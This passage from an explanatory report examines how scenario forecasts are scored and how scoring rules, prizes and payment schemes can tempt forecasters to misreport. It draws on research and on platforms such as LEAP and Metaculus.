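| Infer the errors | Reruns each model under the real conditions in many places, then estimates how its error changes with the conditions | Needs honest reruns by people who now know the outcome |
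| Estimate the missing outcomes | Uses differences between places to estimate what would have happened under each scenario | Needs a good statistical model of the real world |

They tested all three methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the right answers. Scoring only the nearest scenario gave biased results. Inferring the errors reproduced the true pattern of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20. They generally prefer estimating the missing outcomes, because it can use established methods for inferring causes, but they suggest also inferring the errors when possible. They would rely on the nearest scenario alone only as a last resort.

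That last resort resembles the rule for conditional forecasts, but their objection is weaker for a survey like LEAP. A model projects the outcome for exactly 30% vaccination, whereas a LEAP forecaster can answer for the whole range of worlds that the panel might label "rapid", and the rule is proper for that answer. The objection still applies if forecasters imagine the rapid scenario exactly as written, including its prize-winning novels and robot plumbers, and the panel later applies the label to a world that is only the closest match.

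The better approaches have requirements that most AI scenarios don't meet. Each scenario must be defined on a scale that someone can measure afterwards, preferably a continuous one. "Rapid progress" combines research, software, writing and robotics, and has no such scale. Evaluators also need many places where the condition took different values. There is only one frontier of AI capability, but adoption differs between countries and industries, so a scenario such as "40% of firms in this industry use AI" would be much easier to evaluate. If a scenario varies two things at once, such as adoption and regulation, the data must be varied enough to separate their effects.

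Human forecasts are also hard to rerun because the forecasters already know the outcome. For models, Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a stand-in for the model beforehand that gives the expected projection at any value of the scenario variable. A similar method would work for people. An organiser could ask each forecaster to predict growth at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% adoption, then interpolate once the actual adoption rate is known. Howerton and Lessler also recommend writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can later choose a method because it favours a particular model.

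## Whether a forecaster gains by widening or narrowing the scenarios

Under a proper score, a forecaster who has learned nothing new cannot expect to improve their score by moving the ends of a range, but the scoring rule does not prevent them from trying to improve it by redrawing the lines between scenarios.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of US firms using AI agents in 2030 is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%. An organiser asks for an 80% range. The honest answer is 10% to 90%, which leaves a 10% chance on each side. The table gives the expected loss for that answer and for three dishonest ones.

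| | 0 to 100 | 10 to 90 (honest) | 25 to 75 | Only "50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Width, plus 50 for a miss | 100 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| Width, plus 200 for a miss | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Interval score | 100 | 90 | 112.5 | 250 |

Only the interval score makes honesty the best of the four.

### Scores that reward moving the ends

Under hit-or-miss scoring, the loss is 1 if the outcome falls outside the range and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster does best by giving the widest possible range. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, mention studies that nonetheless paid people in proportion to how many of their ranges were right, and one that paid people for correctly estimating how many of their own ranges were right. Anyone can collect the second kind of payment by giving enormous ranges and reporting that all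 of them were right.

Adding a charge for width looks like the obvious repair. If $w$ is the width of the range and $P$ the penalty for a miss, the forecaster with even beliefs misses with probability $1-w/100$, so the expected loss is

$$w+P\left(1-\frac{w}{100}\right)=P+w\left(1-\frac{P}{100}\right).$$

If the penalty $P$ is below 100, every extra point of width raises the loss, so the best report is a single number. If $P$ is above 100, every extra point lowers the loss, so the best report is the whole range. At exactly 100, all ranges do equally well, so no penalty makes 10 to 90 the only best answer.

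The best forecast can therefore depend on the units. If the penalty is 50 and the question is in percentage points, the forecaster should name a single number. If the same share is expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the width is at most 1, far less than the penalty, so the forecaster should answer "0 to 1".

When a forecaster's beliefs have a peak, the best range to report can shrink as uncertainty grows, which is known as Casella's paradox. With bell-curve beliefs and a penalty of 100 for a miss, the best range is 33 wide at a standard deviation of 10, 47 wide at 20 and 45 wide at 30. At 40, the best report is a single number.

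Scores of this kind go back to statisticians' attempts to judge ranges by width and coverage together, as in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions* (Casella and Hwang, 1991). *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) proposed a different loss function to avoid a paradox in interval estimation.

Schlag and van der Weele's own method multiplies instead of adding. The organiser sets outer limits, here 0 and 100, and pays nothing for a miss. For a hit, the payment is

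$$\left(1-\frac{w}{100}\right)^{g},\qquad g=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest coverage the organiser will accept. With $\gamma=0.8$, the forecaster with even beliefs earns most by giving a range 80 wide, for an expected payment of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for 25 to 75 and nothing for 0 to 100. This is a real improvement, but 0 to 80 pays just as well as 10 to 90.

Coverage can also be far above the minimum. If the minimum is 50% and the forecaster's beliefs form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best range is about 30 wide and has an 87% chance of containing the outcome. The best range also depends on the outer limits the organiser sets. If they had been 0 and 200, with $\gamma=0.8$, the forecaster with even beliefs would have done best by answering 0 to 100. Schlag and van der Weele designed the method to find the values a person thinks most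 likely, and it does that whenever beliefs have a single peak, but it doesn't produce ranges with a known coverage, which scoring low and high cases requires.

#### A score that users liked better

Greenberg deliberately gave up properness when designing the range scores for a training app, because test users found the proper score confusing. They could lose points even when their range contained the answer, and they earned no more for an answer in the middle of the range than for one at its edge. Someone who gave a huge range to show that they knew nothing lost a huge number of points. The replacement score gives up to 10 points when the range contains the answer, with more for a narrower range or an answer nearer the middle, and subtracts points when it doesn't.

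The drawback of this rule is that it rewards widening. A forecaster who thinks every share from 0 to 100 is equally likely earns about 2.9 points on average with the honest 80% range, 3.3 with a range from 0 to 100, and 3.5 with a range from −12 to 112, although a share can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. These figures leave out a small allowance that the app adds at each end. Stretching the range beyond the possible values brings more of them close to its middle, where the points are highest. This may do little harm in a game that teaches people to think in ranges, but the rule would be a poor way to rank forecasters.

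### Why neither move pays under the interval score

The interval score for an 80% range adds 10 for every point by which the outcome misses. Take the range from $a$ to $100-a$, whose width is $100-2a$. The outcome falls below $a$ with probability $a/100$, and then misses by $a/2$ on average, so that side adds $a^2/200$ to the expected miss. The other side adds the same. The expected score is therefore

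$$100-2a+10\times\frac{a^2}{100}=100-2a+0.1a^2=90+0.1(a-10)^2.$$

The last form shows that the score is highest, at 90, when $a=10$. Widening or narrowing the range by $d$ points at each end lowers the score by $0.1d^2$. For example, widening it to 0 to 100 lowers the score by 10, and narrowing it to 25 to 75 lowers the score by 22.5.

The pinball loss gives the same answer for each end by itself. If the forecaster reports $l$ as the 10% quantile and $u$ as the 90% quantile, the expected losses are

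$$4.5+\frac{(l-10)^2}{200}\quad\text{and}\quad 4.5+\frac{(u-90)^2}{200}.$$

The interval score is ten times the sum of the two pinball losses. Each end of the range has its own best value, so a mistake at one end can't make up for a mistake at the other. The range 0 to 80 has the right coverage, but both ends are ten points too low. Its pinball losses are 5 each instead of 4.5, and its interval score is 100 instead of 90. The median also has its own best value, since a reported median of $m$ has an expected loss of $12.5+(m-50)^2/200$, which is lowest at $m=50$.

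Small deviations from an honest range worsen the expected score only slightly. A forecaster who answers 15 to 85 has an expected score of 92.5, less than 3% worse than the 90 for an honest answer, although that range has only a 70% chance of containing the outcome. For beliefs that form a bell curve, making an honest 80% range a fifth narrower worsens the expected score by 3.6%, and making it a fifth wider worsens it by 2.9%, but halving the range worsens it by 26% and doubling it by 47%.

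A proper score only weakly discourages mild shading and can take a long time to expose it. The range 15 to 85 beats 10 to 90 on 72% of single questions, because it is narrower and usually still contains the outcome. It loses overall because its occasional misses add more penalty than its narrowness saves. A forecaster who honestly reports 10 to 90 needs about 110 independent questions of this kind to have a 90% chance of being ahead. A contest that rewards only the best forecaster on a handful of questions may therefore favour the narrower range.

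When a small count has several correct ranges, a forecaster can give a wider one without worsening their expected score. Brehmer and Gneiting add that an organiser can't fix this by asking for the shortest correct range.

### Choosing the boundaries

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true probabilities, but only among answers to the same question. Forecasters who write their own scenarios also choose the question, and some questions are much easier to score well on.

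For honest probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$, the expected Brier score is $1-p_1^2-p_2^2-p_3^2$, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster thinks every value on a scale from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the scale is divided into three equal scenarios, each has a one-in-three chance and the expected score is 0.67. If the middle scenario runs from 10 to 90 instead, the probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%, and the expected score improves to 1 − 0.01 − 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.34, although the forecaster knows no more than before. With a middle scenario from 1 to 99, the expected score is 0.04.

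The other proper scores have the same weakness. Moving from equal thirds to 10/80/10 lowers the expected logarithmic score from 1.10 to 0.64 and the expected ranked probability score from 0.44 to 0.18.

The trick can put an ignorant forecaster ahead of a knowledgeable one. Suppose a rival uses equal thirds and has good reasons to give them 60%, 30% and 10%. If those probabilities are right, the rival's expected Brier score is 0.54. Anyone who compares the two averages without looking at the scenarios will rank the ignorant forecaster higher.

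A forecaster can make the middle scenario very wide without intending to. Three scenarios for AI policy might be that no government does anything, that some governments regulate AI, and that every government bans the most advanced systems. These are easy to remember, but nearly all the probability belongs to the middle one. Likewise, someone who divides the yearly number of AI incidents into "fewer than 10", "10 to 10,000" and "more than 10,000" and favors the middle range will be right almost every year.

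A forecaster who can choose the coverage of a range has the same opportunity, because the same beliefs produce a better interval score at 50% coverage than at 80%.

#### Wording that fits every outcome

A scenario defined in words rather than numbers can also be too wide. "AI continues to advance, with significant but uneven effects" describes almost any year, so a judge who has to choose between it and two dramatic alternatives will nearly always choose it.

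Vague words do the same for probabilities. Lewis (2023) describes why people use them in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. Giving a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year can sound like claiming to be accurate to the nearest percent, which invites mockery. "Pretty unlikely" sounds more modest and is easier to defend.

A vague forecast is also easier to score well with if the forecaster can explain it afterwards. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 12% chance that a famine will be declared, but says only that it is "pretty unlikely", which could mean anything from 5% to 25%. If the famine isn't declared, they can say they meant 5%, for a squared error of 0.0025. If it is, they can say they meant 25%, for a squared error of 0.5625. Their expected squared error is 0.88 × 0.0025 + 0.12 × 0.5625 = 0.070, about a third lower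 than the 0.106 they would expect from stating 12%.

Lewis would rather people gave a precise number and said separately how firmly they hold it. If a forecaster has already published a probability in words, the organiser can assign a number to it and announce that number before the outcome is known. To test a scenario description, the organiser can invent ten ways the year might turn out and ask two outsiders to sort them into the three scenarios. If eight or nine go in the middle scenario, the description needs rewriting before anyone assigns it a probability.

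### Taking the boundaries out of the forecaster's hands

The simplest remedy is for someone else to draw the lines and give every forecaster the same ones, as the LEAP survey does.

Boundaries set by an outsider can still be poor. Suppose a forecaster learns that the share of firms will be between 40% and 60%. They can beat the ignorant forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.67 if the scenarios are equal thirds, but by only 0.34 if the middle scenario runs from 10% to 90%, because the ignorant forecaster then already does well. Organisers who want to find out who knows something should therefore set the boundaries so that a simple forecast would make the three scenarios about equally likely.

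When forecasters have already chosen different boundaries, the organiser can compare each forecast with a baseline on the same boundaries. A baseline of equal probabilities always has a Brier score of 0.67 with three scenarios, so the forecaster who reports 10%, 80% and 10% seems to beat it by 0.33 on average. The baseline's probabilities have to come from a distribution over the quantity itself. If that distribution treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the baseline also gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and the forecaster's advantage disappears.

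Greenberg's score for multiple-choice questions works well in the app it was built for, where the organiser writes the options, but it easily goes wrong elsewhere. It subtracts the score of a random guess among the options, then rescales the result so that the maximum is 10 points. If forecasters wrote their own scenarios, it would give the ignorant forecaster with the wide middle scenario about 4.2 points per question, and the equally ignorant one with equal thirds no points.

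Even with a good baseline, forecasters can choose boundaries where they expect to beat it and say nothing about the rest of the scale. A common grid of thresholds prevents this. The organiser asks everyone for the probability that the share will be below 10%, below 20% and so on up to 90%, then adds up the squared errors of the nine answers. A forecaster who thinks all shares are equally likely and reports honestly has an expected total of 1.65.

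The organiser can also put existing three-scenario forecasts on the grid by spreading each scenario's probability evenly between its boundaries. The ignorant forecaster's 10%, 80% and 10% then become the same nine numbers as the equal thirds, so both forecasts have an expected total of 1.65. Wide scenarios no longer help, and they hurt anyone who knows something about the outcome. A forecaster who is sure of a share between 40% and 60%, with every value in that range equally likely, has an expected total of 0.25 with boundaries at 40 and 60, but a worse 0.69 with boundaries at 10 and 90. The total is worse because spreading the probability evenly across the wide scenario discards what they know about where in it the outcome will fall.

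For quantities with no upper limit, such as AI investment or incident counts, the organiser also has to specify, before anyone forecasts, how the top scenario's probability is spread across the values it covers. For forecasts given as ranges, fixing the quantile levels in advance has the same effect.

### What people do with their ranges

Forecasters in experiments usually make their ranges too narrow, which suggests that most aren't padding them to game their scores. In a classic study by Alpert and Raiffa, students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer, but 42% of the ranges missed it, instead of 2%.

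Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave about 130 University of Chicago students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group gave 95% ranges, which contained the truth 43% of the time. A second gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and those ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. A third picked intervals from ready-made scales, from very coarse to very fine, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time, or 46% without the coarsest scale, which was certain to contain it. The widths didn't differ significantly between the groups, so telling people to be 95% sure had little effect.

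To reach 95%, the typical student in the first group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide, and even the best would have needed ranges five times as wide. If someone puts the US population at 200 to 260 million, widening that range fivefold gives 80 to 380 million, and widening it 17-fold gives a range from below zero to 740 million.

Experts do little better. Yaniv and Foster cite a study in which managers estimated quantities in their own industries, giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true values. The ranges did so 38% to 58% of the time. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

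How well forecasters judge their own uncertainty seems to depend on the horizon. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the stated uncertainty in the same survey of professional forecasters with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Most AI scenarios extend further than that.

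#### Readers prefer the narrow range

One reason forecasters give narrow ranges is that people like to receive them. In their earlier *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, along with the right answer, 159. About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the right answer.

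A near miss can be more useful than a range that rules out almost nothing, and the interval score often favors the same estimate as the readers. If both estimates are read as 80% ranges, the narrow one scores 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and the wide one scores 250, where lower is better. The wide estimate wins only if both claim a coverage above 92.5%.

Readers reward a narrow range as soon as they see it, while any penalty for being wrong comes later. Yaniv and Foster suggest that this difference in timing pushes people towards precision. For a forecast about 2030, the delay is several years.

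They also found that people gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 between width and error. The typical error was about equal to the width of the range, so a reader might take "10 to 20 incidents" to mean "about 15, give or take 10".

In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute overly narrow forecasts to a lack of skill. They argue that people know they may be wrong about where the whole distribution lies, but don't know how to widen it to reflect that doubt. If that is right, a forecaster can honestly report a range that is much too narrow, and no scoring rule can fix that by rewarding honesty.

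#### Does paying for accuracy help?

*The case for overconfidence is overstated* objects that few of these experiments paid people in a way that made an honest range their best answer, so the results may reflect how people like to talk rather than what they believe.

In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) ran one of the few experiments that used such payments, basing them on the losses that quantiles minimise. Paid participants gave wider ranges than the control group, and more of their ranges contained the true value. Payment had a stronger effect than feedback and an explicit warning about overconfidence. Krawczyk concludes that narrow ranges are partly a result of too little mental effort.

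In theory, the incentive to correct gross overconfidence is strong. For the forecaster who considers all values from 0 to 100 equally likely, an honest 95% range has an expected interval score of 97.5. A central range with only a 43% chance of containing the outcome, like those of the Chicago students, has a much worse expected score of 368. But forecasters can learn from the penalty only once they see it. A forecaster who has noticed that their 80% ranges contain the truth half the time should widen the next ones. This isn't gaming the score, because the record has changed what they ought to believe.

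In a later field experiment, *Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022), paying forecasters by accuracy made no detectable difference across 2,318 forecasts. In the study, 190 amateur bridge players in Warsaw estimated the probability that the player in charge of each deal would win as many rounds as promised. In two tournaments, three randomly chosen players received a flat 100 zloty each. In two others, three received up to 200 zloty depending on their Brier scores. When players thought success almost impossible, they were wrong about 40% of the time, and when they were almost certain of it, they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

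This is weaker evidence against payment than it looks. About 40 people played in each tournament that paid for accuracy, so a player had roughly an 8% chance of being paid. Forecasting well enough to add 20 zloty to that payment therefore raised a player's expected income by about 1.6 zloty, or 40 euro cents. The players were also forecasting a yes-or-no event, so they didn't have to decide how wide to make a range. Krawczyk and Wilamowski acknowledge that the payments may have been too small.

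Payments that favor broad answers may also have to overcome a stubborn habit of choosing narrow ones. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people predicted a student's department. Participants often chose a narrow category such as physics over the natural sciences, which include physics and so are at least as likely to be correct. They did so even in a version where the broader answer had the higher expected payoff.

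#### Language models

Language models can also give ranges that are too narrow, and in the test on news questions none of them reached 90% coverage when asked for 90%. The newest evidence, from a different kind of question, shows better coverage. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all of which came out after the relevant models' training data ended. The models' 80% ranges had about the right coverage, and their ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

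Two differences may explain the better result. Vivalt's instructions told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the true effect and chance variation in the experiment, which is close to the step that Soll and colleagues say people leave out. Most effects in economics experiments are also small, so a model can estimate the likely scale before it reads the details, an advantage it lacks on a question about AI investment in 2031.

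Optimising a proper score doesn't guarantee that a system's ranges will be wide enough. Chung and colleagues trained a model with the pinball loss on artificial data whose true noise level they knew. During training, the loss on fresh data kept falling while coverage got worse, and the model's final ranges were too narrow for the noise in the data.

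## Prizes, reputation and caution about risk

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to be honest only if their reward rises and falls in proportion to their score. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real forecasting contests reward only the top ranks, because one large prize attracts publicity and saves the organiser from making many small payments.

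### One prize and ten forecasters

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that slow, moderate and rapid AI progress have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the lowest Brier score wins a single prize. If all ten report honestly, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. The table shows what one of them can gain by reporting different probabilities while the other nine stay honest.

| Report (slow, moderate, rapid) | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
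|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% (honest) | 10% | 0.625 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 24%, 50.5%, 25.5% | 75% | 0.625 |

Reporting 100% for rapid progress more than doubles the expected loss but also more than doubles the chance of the prize, because the forecaster wins alone whenever progress is rapid. The best move is to take just one percentage point from the slow scenario and split it between the other two, which beats nine honest rivals unless progress turns out slow.

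The rivals will not stay honest for long either. If five forecasters put 100% on moderate, three on slow and two on rapid, none of them gains by changing their report. An honest report would then never win, because someone always has a perfect score. The ten reports would average 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid, which is close to what the forecasters all believe, but no single report would be useful.

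The same problem affects ranges. Suppose the ten forecasters think an outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Nine give the honest 80% range, 10 to 90, and one gives 10.5 to 89.5. The narrower range has the better interval score whenever the outcome is between 10.4 and 89.6, so that forecaster wins about 79% of the time. If the others switch to the narrower range, someone can beat them by narrowing it again. Narrowing remains the better strategy until the range is 25 to 75, where widening it slightly wins just as often. That supposed 80% range has a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

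Repeating the contest barely helps. The honest range of 10 to 90 beats 10.5 to 89.5 by only 0.025 points per question on average, and the difference on any one question is far larger. The honest range would need more than 10,000 independent questions to have a 90% chance of being ahead.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied two forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating each other. They found that such forecasters should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They note that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Overly narrow ranges in a contest may therefore be a tactic rather than an error of judgement.

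Forecasters do sometimes choose their entries to improve their chances of winning a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball results. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

#### Why many questions don't restore honesty

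Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that such tactics can still help a forecaster however many questions there are, contrary to a common belief among organisers. In their example, the forecaster who benefits is the best one.

A forecaster with a large advantage can improve their chance of winning by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose an expert knows the true chance of each of twelve events, always 10% or 90%, while a rival knows nothing and says 50% every time. The rival's average squared error is 0.25. If the expert reports honestly, four unlikely outcomes are enough to lose, and the expert wins 97.4% of the time. If the expert reports 30% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 90%, it takes five unlikely outcomes to lose, and the chance of winning rises to 99.6%, although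 the expected squared error also rises, from 0.09 to 0.13. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead.

They also show that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each thinks they might win and is unsure enough about the other's reports. These conditions probably hold in some contests on geopolitics or AI policy, as long as nobody has a clear lead.

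### Drawing lots for the prize

An organiser who wants to award a single prize and make honesty strictly the best strategy has to pick the winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues show that no rule that picks the winner without chance can do this. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but with a finite number of possible outcomes, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which they can win. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by reporting another.

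Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. For one question and $n$ forecasters, it works like this:

1. Give each forecaster a loss $L_i$ between 0 and 1 using a proper score. For three scenarios, half the Brier score will do.
2. Start everyone with a chance of $1/n$.
3. Raise or lower that chance by comparing the forecaster's loss with the average loss of the others:

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\Bigl(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}L_j-L_i\Bigr).$$

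4. Draw the winner with these chances, which always add up to 1.

A forecaster's own report affects only $L_i$, so the way to get the best chance of the prize is to make the expected loss as small as possible, which a proper score achieves through honesty. Here is what happens to the forecaster who puts 100% on rapid progress against nine honest rivals:

| Outcome | Own loss | Rivals' loss | Chance of the prize |
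|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.4375 | 4.4% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.1875 | 1.9% |
| Rapid | 0 | 0.4375 | 14.4% |

Averaged over the three scenarios, the chance is 5.6%, against 10% for an honest report.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others, using it for payments rather than odds. The comparison has to use subtraction. If the organiser divided each score by the total of all the scores, forecasters could again gain by misreporting, for the same reason that averaging skill ratios is improper. The loss must also have an upper limit, which rules out the logarithmic score unless the organiser refuses very small probabilities.

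#### How many questions it takes

With several questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across the questions and draw a single winner. Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly, even if the outcomes are linked, and the most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else. But with $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed $2/n$, so the best of ten wins at most 20% of the time.

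Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. This result assumes that outcomes are independent, and the proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy assumes that learning about one question tells forecasters nothing about the others. Questions about AI progress violate both assumptions, because benchmarks, investment and adoption tend to move together in a fast year.

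The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved a much tighter bound than the original on how many are needed. They also proposed giving each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the total score (here higher is better) and $\eta$ is a small constant. This rule encourages honesty only approximately, but any report further than $4\eta$ from the forecaster's belief is a mistake whatever the rivals do. The table uses their formulas to show how many independent questions are enough for a 95% chance that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

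| Method | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best total score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| A lottery on every question | 30,000 | 444,000 |
| Odds proportional to $e^{\eta S}$ | 120,000 | 166,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the standard is loose, since somebody who is 30 points off on every question could still pass. In a milder case, where nine forecasters are all 0.1 worse than the tenth, holding a lottery on every question requires roughly 10,000 questions. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, many for two or three dates, so it collects at most about 200 answers per person each year.

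The alternative doesn't avoid this problem either when there are few questions. Suppose the organiser accepts reports within five points of the truth, so $\eta=0.0125$. After 200 questions, a forecaster who is 0.1 better than nine equal rivals has a 12.5% chance of the prize, and each rival has 9.7%. A lottery therefore rewards honesty well but is a poor way to identify the best forecaster. The organiser can do that separately, using the same honest reports, as long as a high place in the published ranking isn't itself a prize.

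### Forecasters who dislike risk

Paying every forecaster in proportion to their score removes the contest, but honest forecasting is then the best strategy only for people who care about their average payment and not about how much it varies.

Suppose the organiser pays $200 minus the interval score to the earlier forecaster, whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The honest range, 10 to 90, pays $120 if it contains the outcome, but only $20 if the outcome is 0 or 100. A range from 7 to 93 pays $114 if it contains the outcome and never less than $44. Its average payment is $109.10, against $110 for the honest range, and a cautious person may accept the lower average to get the higher minimum. The wider range is the best choice for someone who values each doubling of the payment equally, so an organiser who takes it at face value will mistake an 86% range for an 80% one.

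How much this matters depends on the stakes. If the same person thinks of the payment as a small addition to $50,000 in savings, their best range is almost exactly their honest one. Caution probably distorts forecasts more when a career depends on them than when only a $200 payment does.

In theory, letting a forecaster's score set their chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of the size of their payment, solves the problem. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) has the organiser draw a random number and pay the prize if the forecaster's loss is below it. In the example, the interval score of any range within 0 to 100 can't exceed 1,000, so the organiser draws a number between 0 and 1,000, and an honest forecaster wins with a probability of 91%. Because there are only two possible payments, cautious people and gamblers both want the best chance of the larger one, which they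 get by being honest. The lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues have the same advantage.

The reward for honesty can be very small, though. The range from 7 to 93 wins with a probability of 90.9%.

### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this method on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn. The students knew the chance of red, for example 80%, and only had to report it. A student who reported $q$ won an \$8 prize with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue.

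All the students were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning that went with each possible answer, and another did not.

| What students saw | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|
| The chances for every answer | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |
| No figures | 21.7% |

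The fuller explanation nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of the first group's reports were false, and the false ones leaned towards 50%. Another group learned the chances only through feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The figures on the screen may explain the misreporting. When the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, which looks better to anyone who doesn't weight the two cases by their likelihood. It lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some students said they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did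 not predict who misreported.

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. A reanalysis can't show whether other people would behave the same way, but a different experiment points in a similar direction. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such methods with simply asking people, and found that the theoretically better methods did not always produce better data.

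The same temptation exists with three scenarios. Suppose an organiser awards a prize with a probability of one minus half the Brier score, and a forecaster holds the economists' average beliefs of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Reporting those beliefs honestly gives the forecaster a 44% chance of winning if progress is rapid and a 70% chance overall. Reporting one third for each scenario gives a 67% chance whatever happens. A forecaster who does this lowers their overall chance of winning by three percentage points and more than doubles their stated chance of rapid progress.

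Proper scores are still worth using despite these problems. Danz and colleagues cite earlier work in which proper scores did better than improper ones, which in turn did better than no incentive. But the problems are a reason to tell forecasters plainly that honesty maximises their reward, and to keep the formula in an appendix for those who want it. Only one of the 60 students who saw no figures asked for the details afterwards.

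### How forecasting platforms pay

LEAP relies mostly on flat pay. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters half as much. They also award prizes for accuracy and, in each survey, for the best written reasons. People and language models judge the reasons by criteria that the organisers keep secret to prevent gaming.

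LEAP's accuracy prizes could encourage exaggerated forecasts. Murphy and colleagues themselves warn that large prizes for top performers can have this effect, and they have left the exact prize formula for later updates. LEAP could easily pay in proportion to accuracy. The usual objection is the cost of paying everybody, but LEAP already pays every panelist for every survey.

Metaculus takes each forecaster's logarithmic score on a question and subtracts the other forecasters' average score, much as Kilgour and Gerchak do. Under its published tournament rules, it adds up these differences (here higher is better), pays nothing to forecasters with a negative total, and divides the prize money among the rest in proportion to the *square* of their totals.

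Squaring total scores to set prize shares rewards risk when totals are small. A forecaster with a certain total of 10 gets 100 shares of the prize money, while an even gamble between 0 and 18 gets 162 on average, even though its average total is only 9. With a total of 500 built up over many questions, a gamble of the same size, ending on either 490 or 508, gets about 249,100 shares on average, fewer than the 250,000 from staying at 500. So the rule gives people with a good record over many questions little reason to misreport their forecasts, but it gives them more reason in a short tournament.

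The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a simpler scheme. Panelists receive $200 for each of two half-years, and those in the top accuracy tier receive another $300. When a bonus has a threshold, people just below it have a reason to exaggerate, while people safely above it have a reason to hedge.

Status can have the same effect without any money. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster, which people still use now that the tournament is over.

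### Attention, safety and payment in 2030

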